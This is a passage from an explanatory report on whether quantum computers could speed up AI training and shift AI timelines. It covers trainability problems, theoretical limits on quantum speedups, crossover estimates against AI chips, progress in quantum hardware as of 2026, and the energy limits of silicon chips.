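Another approach replaces the neural network itself with a quantum circuit. The circuit has adjustable settings, usually the angles of its operations, and a classical computer tunes them to reduce the error. This avoids HHL's long calculations, so researchers hoped it would work on the small, error-prone quantum computers already available.

Such circuits are hard to train. Training adjusts each setting using the slope, which is how much the error changes when the setting moves slightly. In many large quantum circuits, the slopes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so the error is nearly flat across almost all possible settings. Researchers call these flat regions barren plateaus.

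Measuring the slopes also takes many runs of the circuit, because each run gives a random result and a precision of ε requires about 1/ε² runs. If the typical slope halves with every added qubit, it is about one millionth at 20 qubits, and detecting it takes about a trillion runs. At a million runs a second, that is nearly 12 days for one setting in one training step. At 30 qubits, it would take over 30,000 years.

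Another advantage of classical networks is backpropagation, which finds the slopes for all the weights at once using only a few times the computation needed to run the network. There is no efficient quantum equivalent.

Researchers can design circuits that avoid barren plateaus, but the features that make a circuit easy to train often make it easy to simulate on a classical computer too. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off between what a circuit can express, how easily it trains and how hard it is to simulate a central unsolved problem of the field. Some trainable circuits do seem to be beyond classical simulation. But Acampora and colleagues report that no claimed quantum advantage on ordinary data sets has survived systematic comparison with well-tuned classical models.

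One experiment attracted attention because it used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is open and has 8 billion parameters. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a small quantum module improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. Several of the researchers work at Multiverse Computing, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

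The module takes the 4,096 numbers entering one part of the model, splits them into 1,024 groups of four and applies a learned rotation to each group. Four numbers fit into the amplitudes of two qubits, so an IBM quantum computer can carry out each rotation. Measurement loses the numbers' signs, so a classical computer has to restore them.

The quantum hardware contributed nothing to the 1.4%. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the module and calculated its perplexity on classical computers, because running the full test on the quantum computer would have cost too much. When they replaced the module with an ordinary matrix that had no quantum restrictions, perplexity improved by 3.3%. The module had far fewer adjustable parameters, 6,144 compared with the matrix's 16.8 million, but a classical computer can use the same compact design. On tests of knowledge, the modified model scored within one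 percentage point of the original.

The quantum computer processed one passage of text in about 264 minutes. The figures for circuits imply that the passage had about 83 tokens (words or parts of words), so each token took more than three minutes. A classical chip could do the module's work for one token with about 16,000 multiplications, roughly two-millionths of what the whole model needs.

The paper's case for quantum hardware depends on the possibility that larger modules could eventually do something a classical chip can't. But in simulations of the hardware's noise on a smaller model, perplexity was 35 times worse with three qubits per group than with two, and with four the output was random. Aizpurua and colleagues call the run a demonstration of feasibility and don't claim a computational advantage. The run is very weak evidence about AI timelines.

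### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Shor's algorithm depends on a repeating pattern, and Tang's work removed several speedups that had seemed not to need such special structure. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured more generally that an exponential quantum advantage requires structure in the input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proved this for yes-or-no questions in November 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof while running inside a research system that Turturean had built at the company Physical Superintelligence, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gave a second proof the same month.

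The theorem concerns how often a computer has to read its input. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical computer opens one box at a time. A quantum computer can act on a superposition of boxes, though this doesn't reveal everything inside them.

Suppose a quantum algorithm makes *T* reads of its input and then answers yes or no. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2*T*. Turturean proved that any such polynomial that isn't nearly constant has an influential bit. If the polynomial has variance *v* and degree *d*, there is a bit for which the average squared change in value from flipping it is at least (*v* ÷ *d*)⁷.

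A classical computer can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes the value into the polynomial, and looks for the most influential bit in what remains. It stops when the probability of a yes barely depends on the unread bits. To get within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs, it needs at most

(4*T*)⁸ ÷ (ε¹⁴ × δ⁸)

reads. For ten quantum reads and 10% for both ε and δ, this is about 7 × 10³⁴, so nobody will replace a quantum computer this way. The formula matters because of how it grows. Doubling the number of quantum reads multiplies the classical limit by 256, whereas with an exponential advantage, each additional quantum read could multiply the number of classical reads needed.

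The theorem still allows many quantum speedups. It concerns only how many times a computer reads its input, not how long it spends on the rest of the calculation. It applies to most inputs chosen uniformly at random, so it doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs have a periodic pattern that almost no random input has. It also allows smaller speedups such as Grover's. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, note that the equivalent claim is false for search problems, where the computer must produce a whole solution. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads of a random input.

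Unlike random strings, the text and images used to train AI are full of regularities, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum advantage in learning from them. But it does mean that anyone who promises exponentially fewer reads should be able to say which regularity the algorithm exploits. Tomašev and colleagues, who are optimistic about the field, concede that many real-world problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

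### Saving memory

A quantum computer might save memory as well as reads. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proves that a quantum computer can perform some standard learning tasks with exponentially less memory than a classical one. The tasks include sorting items into two categories and dimension reduction (summarising many measurements with a few numbers). The result doesn't need QRAM or any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for classical computers.

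The method, quantum oracle sketching, uses each piece of data once and then discards it. In the simplest case, there are *N* possible items, each labelled 0 or 1, and the computer receives random examples. For each example labelled 1, it rotates that item's amplitude by a small angle. After *M* examples, each item has come up about *M* ÷ *N* times. If each rotation is 180° × *N* ÷ *M*, the rotations for each item labelled 1 add up to about 180°, which flips the sign of its amplitude. The computer then has all the labels in superposition without having stored the examples.

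This sketch can be used for only one read, and its error shrinks as the computer processes more examples. For a dataset of *N* items, an algorithm that makes *Q* reads with a total error of ε needs about *NQ*² ÷ ε examples. With a million items, ten reads and an error of 1%, it needs around 10 billion. Examples can repeat, but the computer has to process them each time.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on film reviews, which they sorted into positive and negative, and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, which are reliable qubits each made from many error-prone physical ones. Classical methods that process data as it arrives needed 10,000 times more memory, and those that store the data needed a million times more. The researchers did not run these tests on a quantum computer, and simulating the full circuits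 was impractical, so they predicted the quantum method's accuracy from their theorems. The classical methods were general-purpose, so one designed for film reviews might do better.

This method wouldn't speed up the training of a language model. The quantum computer still has to take in all the data, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the size of the data set. According to Zhao and colleagues, a classical computer with enough memory has a similar running time and may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker.

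Classical machines seldom lack enough memory for tasks of this kind. The theorem for classification applies to classical machines whose memory is somewhat smaller than the number of features, such as different words in the reviews. Storing one 4-byte number for each of a billion features takes 4 gigabytes, which is less memory than most laptops have.

A small quantum memory couldn't replace the memory in AI chips, which makes up most of their component cost. The chips use that memory to hold a model's weights and intermediate results, which they have to read back accurately and repeatedly. By Holevo's theorem, 60 qubits can return only about 60 bits. The quantum method works because the user wants only the answers to a limited set of questions and never needs the data back. The theorems about this method also cover much simpler tasks than training a language model, which involves adjusting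 many layers of weights together.

The saving could be useful where data arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders and large telescopes. Zhao and colleagues also prove that when the data keep changing, a classical machine with too little memory needs vastly more examples. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a module of under 300 logical qubits that sits beside a language model and records everything the model processes. But the user could ask the module only certain kinds of questions, and only a limited number of them, and loading data into it might remain too slow even in the long run.

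### Learning hidden patterns and making training data

The most promising uses of quantum computers in AI avoid loading large amounts of ordinary data. One possible use is finding hidden periodic patterns, as Shor's algorithm does. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) studies a simple network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with unknown weights, and applies a periodic function to the result. Gradient descent, the usual training method, follows the slope of the error. It fails on this problem because the error is almost the same whichever weights it tries. For inputs that follow a bell curve, the number of slope measurements it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The quantum algorithm uses a Fourier transform to find the function's period along each input, which reveals the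 weights. The computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs.

The algorithm starts from a superposition of all the possible inputs paired with the right outputs. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that preparing this from ordinary examples would probably take exponentially long and cancel the advantage. They suggest applying the algorithm to an already trained network, which can supply the outputs itself. The quantum computer could then look for a simpler description of how the network works. Researchers have found some periodic features inside language models, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but it would be more useful for understanding models than for training them. The quantum advantage has also been proven only against certain kinds of classical algorithm, although related results suggest that the problem is hard for others too.

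A more practical idea is to train classical AI models on data from quantum computers' simulations of molecules and materials. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, and simulating them exactly can take a classical computer exponentially long. A quantum computer could calculate properties such as the energy of a molecule. This avoids HHL's problems with input and output, because the description of a molecule is short and the answer is a few numbers. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be quantum computing's earliest real-world contribution to AI.

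Spiropulu and Neven make the strongest case that quantum computers could help AI where data is scarce. Both have a professional stake in the technology, since Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company. One of their examples is a fusion reactor just before ignition, when the fuel reaches temperatures and pressures like those in the core of Jupiter for less than a billionth of a second. Experiments produce very little data on how electrons behave in those conditions, and classical simulations are inadequate. They also expect quantum computers to help work out the shapes of proteins attached to other molecules, because AI models such as AlphaFold have too few examples of them.

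Quantum-generated data are worth buying only if they are more accurate than anything a classical computer can produce at a reasonable price. Chemists still disagree about how often that will be true for calculations on molecules in their lowest-energy state, the most common kind. A small number of expensive quantum results must also improve a model more than a large number of cheap classical ones. Acampora and colleagues describe an early test in which researchers adjusted a general model of atomic forces using a few energies calculated on a quantum computer. The model improved for some materials but not for others. Classical methods are also improving every year, largely because of AI.

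If it works, this would speed up AI for chemistry, materials science and parts of biology. But the AI timelines in the previous section depend mainly on how quickly AI systems learn to write code and do AI research. Developers train AI systems in those skills on text, software and problems with checkable answers, and simulated molecules would do very little to improve them.

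## When a quantum computer would beat AI chips

A quantum algorithm can need far fewer steps than a classical one and still finish later, because each quantum step takes longer and costs more. The saving in steps usually grows with the size of the problem, while the disadvantage per step stays roughly the same. Many quantum algorithms therefore have a crossover point, a problem size above which the quantum computer finishes first. Quantum computers could speed up AI training only if developers have problems that large.

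### How to calculate a crossover point

Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, give a simple formula. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes a classical computer *f*(*n*) steps and a quantum computer *g*(*n*) steps, and the classical computer can do *C* steps in the time the quantum computer needs for one. The crossover point is the value of *n* at which

*f*(*n*) = *C* × *g*(*n*)

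The comparison is between machines that cost about the same, because a buyer with a fixed budget doesn't care whether a far more expensive supercomputer could beat both. The quantum computer also needs enough qubits to run the problem.

Choi and colleagues estimate *C* at about a million. IBM's quantum computers took 555 nanoseconds to run a gate (one basic operation on the qubits), which is about 2 million gates a second, while a fast ordinary processor runs at 5 billion cycles a second. They round this ratio up to 10,000, then multiply it by 100 to account for error correction.

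Grover's search algorithm needs about √*n* steps where a classical search needs *n*. With *C* = 10⁶, the crossover comes when *n* = 10⁶ × √*n*, so the list must have at least 10¹² items. If *C* is 100 times larger, the list must be 10,000 times longer. For exponential speedups, the crossover depends much less on *C*. If the classical computer needs 2^*n* steps and the quantum computer *n*², it comes at an *n* of about 30.

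One example is a search through DNA. A human genome has about three billion letters, so a library of a few hundred genomes would be long enough for Grover's algorithm to be faster than a classical search. But loading the data cancels the speedup unless the user runs many searches on it.

### A slowdown of ten trillion

For AI work, a quantum computer should be compared with an AI chip rather than an ordinary processor, because AI chips do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, repeated the calculation with an AI chip and got a slowdown of 10¹³ for the quantum computer. This is the product of 10³ for slower gates, 10² for error correction, and 10⁸ for the difference in parallel arithmetic per dollar.

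They checked the total against rental prices. A 27-qubit IBM processor cost $1.60 a second and, after error correction, would deliver about 10⁵ logical operations per dollar. Nvidia's H100 chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour and delivers about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. This slowdown is ten million times as large as the one in the earlier paper, even though Neil Thompson worked on both. Comparing the quantum computer with an AI chip instead of an ordinary processor accounts for four of the seven orders of magnitude, and including error correction in the price comparison accounts for two. The last order of magnitude comes from using a smaller quantum machine and from rounding.

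The factor of 10⁸ is the least stable of the three because rental prices for rare experimental machines could fall quickly. Even without it, gate speed and error correction would still leave a slowdown of 10⁵.

With a slowdown of 10¹³, Grover's algorithm is faster only when 10¹³ × √*n* is less than *n*, so the list must have more than 10²⁶ items. Searching 10²⁶ items would take 10¹³ quantum steps, or about 16 years at 20,000 logical steps a second (2 million gates a second, divided by 100 for error correction). Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for any one calculation within AI training, which is enough to search about 3 × 10²¹ items. Extra qubits wouldn't help, since fewer than 90 are enough to number 10²⁶ items.

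For four AI tasks, the table compares the problem size at which a quantum computer would beat AI chips with the size developers work with. The figure for hyperparameter search comes from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas at today's slowdown, with constant factors set to one.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Size needed | Size in current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices | *n*³ | *n*² | 10¹³ rows | About 16,000 rows |
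| Attention, which compares every token in a text with every other | *n*² | *n*^1.5 | 10²⁶ tokens | 10¹³ tokens in a whole training set |
| Hyperparameter search, which tries out training settings | *n* | √*n* | 10²⁴ settings | Several hundred |
| Clustering, which groups similar training data | *n* | log *n* | 5 × 10¹⁴ items | 10¹³ tokens |

The matrix multiplication row matters most because matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running a language model. The shortfall there is a factor of about 600 million. The quantum method also gives only approximate answers, takes longer when they have to be more accurate, and needs QRAM to read the matrices.

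Clustering is the task where a quantum computer comes closest to beating AI chips. Developers use it to remove duplicates and select useful training data, and data sets have been growing. But the quantum method needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups, and the number of steps it takes rises steeply with the number of groups. By the published formula, sorting 10¹³ items into *k* groups takes roughly 10¹³ ÷ *k* times fewer steps than the classical method. With 1,000 groups, that is a 10¹⁰-fold reduction, which would need to be a thousand times larger to make up for the slowdown. Even then, only data preparation would speed up, not training.

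One proposal for using a quantum computer to train an ordinary neural network directly would reduce the number of steps by a factor proportional to the number of connections per neuron. Llama 3 405B, a large open model, has about 16,000 connections per neuron, so the reduction could be at most about 16,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also projected the hardware forward. They fitted trends to superconducting quantum computers, which use chilled electrical circuits as qubits and have faster gates than most rivals. For the number of physical qubits they followed the 90th percentile of machines, because the very largest often sacrifice quality for quantity. For error rates they followed the best fifth. The number of physical qubits in each logical qubit then comes from the formula

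[4 × log(√10 × *p* ÷ *q*) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ *p*) + 1]²

where *p* is the physical error rate and *q* is the logical error rate the user wants, here 10⁻¹⁸. An error rate of 0.1% requires about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, and 0.01% requires 900. In their model, that improvement would also make a machine about nine times as productive. Qubits with a tenth of the errors would therefore remove only about one of the thirteen orders of magnitude.

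Across a range of growth rates and values for the unknown constants in the algorithms, matrix multiplication almost always stayed out of reach until after 2050 unless gate speed improved much faster. Trapped-ion machines, which store qubits in electrically charged atoms, make fewer errors, but the gates in the paper's commercial example were each about a thousand times slower and a thousand times more expensive than superconducting gates.

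### Training a network with a quantum solver

These comparisons each cover a single operation. In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, which would turn many training steps into one system of linear equations and solve it with HHL, the quantum algorithm for such systems. Each training step changes the weights by amounts that depend on products of weights, so the original equations aren't linear. The method makes them linear with Carleman linearization, which treats each product as a separate unknown and drops products above a certain length. A network with a million weights, and products of up to three weights, gives about 10¹⁸ unknowns. A quantum computer can represent those in the amplitudes of about 60 qubits, plus a few more to track the training steps.

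Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated how long this would take for 100 steps of training an image-recognition network. They assumed only 100 of the network's weights are nonzero, however large the network is. They made three comparisons, each including more of the work than the last. The last column of the table applies their formula for ordinary training to a network of the same size.

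| Work included | Classical rival | Crossover point | Time at the crossover | Ordinary training at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum solver only | Classical solver for the same equations | 10³ parameters | 10⁹ seconds (30 years) | 3 minutes |
| Solver, input and readout | Classical solver for the same equations | 10⁶ parameters | 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) | 2 days |
| Full pipeline | Ordinary training | About 10²¹ parameters | About 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) | The same |

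The first two crossover points look encouraging only because they compare the quantum computer with a very slow classical method. Nobody would train a network by solving 10¹⁸ equations on a classical computer, because ordinary gradient descent would finish in two days.

Readout causes the jump from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ seconds because the computer has to solve the equations again for every measurement. Estimating 100 weights to within 1% takes 100³ ÷ 0.01², or 10¹⁰, runs. The solver's total running time rises with the fifth power of the number of nonzero weights. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, the quantum computer doesn't become faster than AI chips at any size once readout is included.

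The full pipeline also has to calculate the coefficients of the equations, which for an ordinary network means computing the gradient (the direction in which to change each weight) on a classical computer. The quantum method needs one gradient where ordinary training needs 100, one for each step, so it can be at most about 100 times as fast, however large the network. The crossover point of 10²¹ parameters is also more than a billion times the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion.

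Wolf and colleagues are open about how much these figures depend on their assumptions. The table gives rough sizes for the main ones.

| Assumption | Alternative | Effect of the change on the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| The classical processor does 10⁹ operations a second | An H100 chip is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ | About 2 million times higher |
| A logical gate takes 10 nanoseconds | One round of superconducting error correction takes about 1.1 microseconds | At least 100 times higher |
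| The cost of the solver grows with the square of the condition number and of the required precision | A newer solver avoids both squares | About 400,000 times lower |
| 100 weights are nonzero | 1,000 weights are nonzero | About 100,000 times higher |

The slow processor and the fast gates both favour the quantum computer, while the older solver counts against it. The estimate uses the older solver because nobody had published a detailed resource estimate for the newer one. With the newer solver alone, the crossover point would drop to around 10¹⁵ parameters, and replacing the processor with a single H100 would push it back to about 10²¹. The estimate also leaves out the resources needed to prepare T gates, the most resource-intensive kind of quantum gate, and assumes that small errors always die away during training, which isn't true of most networks.

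The estimate assumes no parallel processing on either side. Developers already split training across thousands of AI chips. The 10¹⁰ readout runs are independent, so they could also be split across many quantum computers, but the owner would have to pay for all those machines. On a fixed budget, parallelism favours AI chips by a factor of 10⁸.

### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Error correction has improved quickly. In October, Quantinuum (2026) announced a record "99.9995% logical fidelity" on its trapped-ion computer Helios, which it described as five errors in a million operations. The operations were repeated error checks on a single stored logical qubit. The estimate comes from only three failures in 580,000 checks (EconoTimes, 2026), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per million.

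An error-correcting code's strength depends on its distance. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) tested all three on Helios, and the logical error rate fell about 12-fold with each increase in distance, according to Ivezic's *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (2026). A fault-tolerant quantum computer needs this steady fall, because it means adding qubits makes the machine more reliable.

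Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing information in them. At distance 5, gates between two logical qubits on Helios failed about 7 times in 100,000, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Measures Two-Qubit Gate Errors at Distance 5 on Helios* (2026), and the machine couldn't run the larger gate circuits at distance 7. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and the distance-7 memory used 73 of them for one logical qubit. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Reports Lower Helios Memory Errors, Higher Qubit Use* (2026) adds that researchers still have to show that stronger protection also improves another process that universal computation requires.

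Superconducting machines are faster but make more errors. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) cites a distance-7 memory with 1.4 errors per thousand rounds, about 270 times the Helios rate, and only a 2.1-fold improvement per step. If each machine kept improving at its own current rate per step, the trapped-ion code would need about 1,400 physical qubits per logical qubit to reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, and the superconducting code would need about 20,000.

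The more reliable quantum computers are slower. In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a December 2025 talk published on Quantum Frontiers, the physicist John Preskill said that ion traps run orders of magnitude slower than superconducting processors. Neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in place with lasers, take about a millisecond for each round of error correction, compared with about a microsecond on some solid-state machines. To replace AI chips, a quantum computer would need to be as reliable as an ion trap and at least as fast as a superconducting processor.

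Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare because companies use the term differently. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes a machine with 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its distance-2 code can detect an error but not correct it, so its logical qubits are much less protected than the single one in the Helios record. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports about nine errors per million rounds for two logical qubits in a 20-qubit code, after discarding 0.4% of runs.

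In the largest logical calculation among these demonstrations, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to run 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. The effective logical error rates were ten times lower than the physical ones. The smallest crossover in the Wolf estimate would take 10¹⁷ T gates, or 10⁹ seconds at 10 nanoseconds per gate.

IBM calls the result quantum advantage, meaning a calculation that classical computers can't practically do. The task was a new variant of random circuit sampling, in which the computer applies a complicated series of gates and reports what it measures. The variant makes it easier to check that the machine ran the circuit accurately, but the samples have no obvious use in AI.

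A second demonstration in September used no error correction. Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, reports that IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk r2 produced a million samples in 19 seconds. The researchers estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 110 years and 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at its rated speed could do that many operations in about 70 days, if the calculation can use low-precision numbers. A better classical method could reduce the time further, as happened after Google announced a similar result in 2019.

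Better algorithms have also reduced the estimated hardware needed for code-breaking. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated that breaking a standard code would take 20 million physical qubits, and in 2025 Gidney cut this to under one million. He reduced the number of logical qubits, stored idle ones more compactly and found a more efficient way to perform the resource-intensive gates. Both estimates assume a physical error rate of 0.1%, so the reduction came entirely from better methods. Crossover estimates for AI could fall in the same way, although a 20-fold reduction is small compared with a slowdown of 10¹³.

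The companies expect fault-tolerant machines soon. Quantinuum is aiming for 2029, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that the two companies plan to build one together in about two years. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones. Companies have delivered 27 and missed the date on two, and the other 21 are still ahead. That is a good record, though for some deliveries the only evidence is the company's own claim.

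Outsiders' extrapolations have been less accurate. Choi and colleagues projected from IBM's roadmap that its systems would have 40,000 physical qubits by 2026 or 2027, more than 300 times as many as Nighthawk r2 has. Even if the companies meet their dates, the first fault-tolerant machines will be far too small and slow for AI training.

### Indirect effects on chips and AI research

A quantum computer that never trains a model might still affect AI timelines by giving researchers better materials for ordinary chips or new ideas. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) doubted that it would provide new ideas. They advised AI researchers to treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator", a device that does certain known calculations faster. It could make practical some existing methods that had been too slow, but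 they didn't expect it to show researchers how to formulate problems they don't yet understand.

Sevilla and Moreno based this view mainly on past results. Quantum algorithms had provided faster ways to solve problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, such as factoring, but the two knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied the precise statement. They called their article exploratory and allowed for rare exceptions in which quantum research inspires new algorithms. One exception is Ewin Tang's classical sampling methods, which grew out of a quantum algorithm for recommending products. But Tang developed them without a working quantum computer, so even this benefit doesn't depend on progress in the hardware.

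If quantum computers are only accelerators, they affect AI timelines through effective compute, like any other hardware. The arithmetic in "How many years a hardware gain is worth in AI forecasts" can then convert their speedup into years. Below the crossover point, there is no gain to convert because quantum computers don't beat AI chips.

Sevilla and Moreno left open whether quantum simulations of materials would lead to better ordinary chips. That is a reasonable hope, because electrons' behaviour determines how a chip material conducts and switches. But the simulations are still small. Preskill describes recent ones of a 6 × 6 grid of electrons that used more than 4,000 two-qubit gates. These are already too large for an exact classical calculation, but simulating much larger grids will need error correction.

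Quantum computers are also least useful for the materials that chipmakers know best. Preskill notes on Quantum Frontiers that physicists developed semiconductors and lasers by studying materials whose electrons are only weakly correlated, meaning that each behaves fairly independently. Classical methods handle these materials well. A quantum computer should be most useful for strongly correlated materials, such as high-temperature superconductors, so it is more likely to help develop a new kind of device than a better silicon transistor.

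Any such device would take a long time to reach data centres. Engineers would need a fault-tolerant quantum computer, a useful prediction from it, a way to make the material, and a factory that could produce the devices by the billion. AI may also predict a useful material before a quantum computer does, though Preskill says AI models still lack training data on strongly correlated materials.

AI could also speed up quantum engineering, for example by improving decoding, in which a classical computer works out from the error checks what went wrong. *Quantum Technologies* cites a superconducting system whose decoder took 63 microseconds on average to respond, compared with 1.1 microseconds for a round of checks. A faster decoder would shorten any calculation that has to wait for its result. AI systems could also look for better error-correcting codes, gate designs and algorithms, and one has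 already proved a theorem about the limits of quantum speedups.

Using AI to speed up quantum engineering would bring quantum computers sooner, but it would change AI timelines little. AI systems that could save decades of work in quantum engineering could probably do most AI research too, and the milestones in the forecasts would already have passed. The same systems would also improve AI chips and classical algorithms, so quantum computers might not catch up even as they improved.

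### Results that would change the answer

Many of the proposals, including clustering and the fast methods for certain wide and deep networks, need efficient QRAM, which isn't available yet. Gundlach and colleagues explain why even that may not be enough. The leading design reads *n* items in about log *n* active steps, but it contains about *n* components, and correcting errors in all of them would cancel the saving. Without error correction, it may only work for up to about 2⁴⁰ (10¹²) items. At today's slowdown, an algorithm that replaces *n* steps with log *n* needs 5 × 10¹⁴ items to beat AI chips, so engineers would also have to shrink the slowdown about 400-fold for it to do so at 10¹² items. The methods for wide and deep networks also give a trained network's answers without producing weights that a developer could copy to ordinary chips.

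Much faster gates would help with matrix multiplication. For matrices with 16,000 rows, the slowdown would have to fall from 10¹³ to about 16,000. That would take 29 years if quantum operations per dollar doubled every year relative to AI chips. Because AI chips improve by about 49% a year, that doubling would require quantum operations per dollar to triple every year. A stall in chip progress would make the target easier to reach, and photonic quantum computers, which use light, might have much faster gates. Quantum computers would still need QRAM in either case.

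The most important result would be a new algorithm that needs little input and output. In the Wolf estimate, the solver alone beats its classical counterpart at only 1,000 parameters, but the advantage disappears when the computer has to load the gradients and read out the weights. Wolf and colleagues suggest looking for training problems whose equations follow from a short rule, so the quantum computer can generate the coefficients as it needs them. They also suggest redesigning the rest of the pipeline to use partial solutions, which might avoid the 10¹⁰ repetitions.

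Researchers could recognise such an algorithm without a large quantum computer by counting its gates, adding the operations needed to load data and read out results, and comparing the total with ordinary training on current AI chips. A crossover point at or below about 10¹² parameters, with a running time of months, would be a good reason to treat quantum computing as a near-term factor in an AI forecast rather than a distant one. Gidney's estimate for code-breaking shows that the result of such a calculation can change sharply within a few years, before anyone builds the machine.

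## Other new hardware and the limits of silicon

Quantum computers are unlikely to train AI models soon, so for the next few years hardware progress depends on silicon chips and any classical alternatives that could outperform them. Silicon chips can still improve, but much more in energy efficiency than in transistor size. Most of the proposed alternatives would reduce the time or energy needed for multiplication, but AI chips already spend much of their time and energy moving data.

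### Transistor size and energy

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that this gives each transistor a square about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. In the densest current processes, the gates that switch transistors on and off are about 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that this distance would shrink to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit only about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area. The physical limit is further away. Estimates of the smallest workable transistor width range from 2.5 to 15 nanometres, and even 15 would allow a tenfold increase in density.

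An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, used the limit on transistor size to estimate that a graphics chip could perform at most 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. According to Nvidia, the general-purpose units of its current Rubin chip perform 1.3 × 10¹⁴, already within that range. But Rubin's specialised matrix units perform 2 × 10¹⁵ on slightly shortened 32-bit numbers, so its designers exceeded the estimated maximum by using the transistors differently.

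Energy has a firmer limit. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27°C, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that present logic gates use between 1,000 and a million times the Landauer minimum each time they switch.

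Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, applies the principle to the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers. Producing one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, six and a half orders of magnitude fewer.

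Ordinary chips can't get that close, because they need extra energy to store bits reliably and to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated a practical limit from the formula

energy per operation = *N* × (*Q* + *C* × *L* × *V*²)

where *N* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* is the heat from each switch, *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is the length of wire per transistor and *V* is the supply voltage. Their central estimate is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times as many as the H100 performs. One standard deviation either way runs from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

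Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 16 years, or until about 2038. Progress on 16-bit arithmetic has recently been slower, while Nvidia has concentrated on shorter number formats. By the figures in Sharma (2026), *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Rubin draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so it performs about 2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. That is only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's figure after four years, whereas the trend would have given a nearly fourfold gain.

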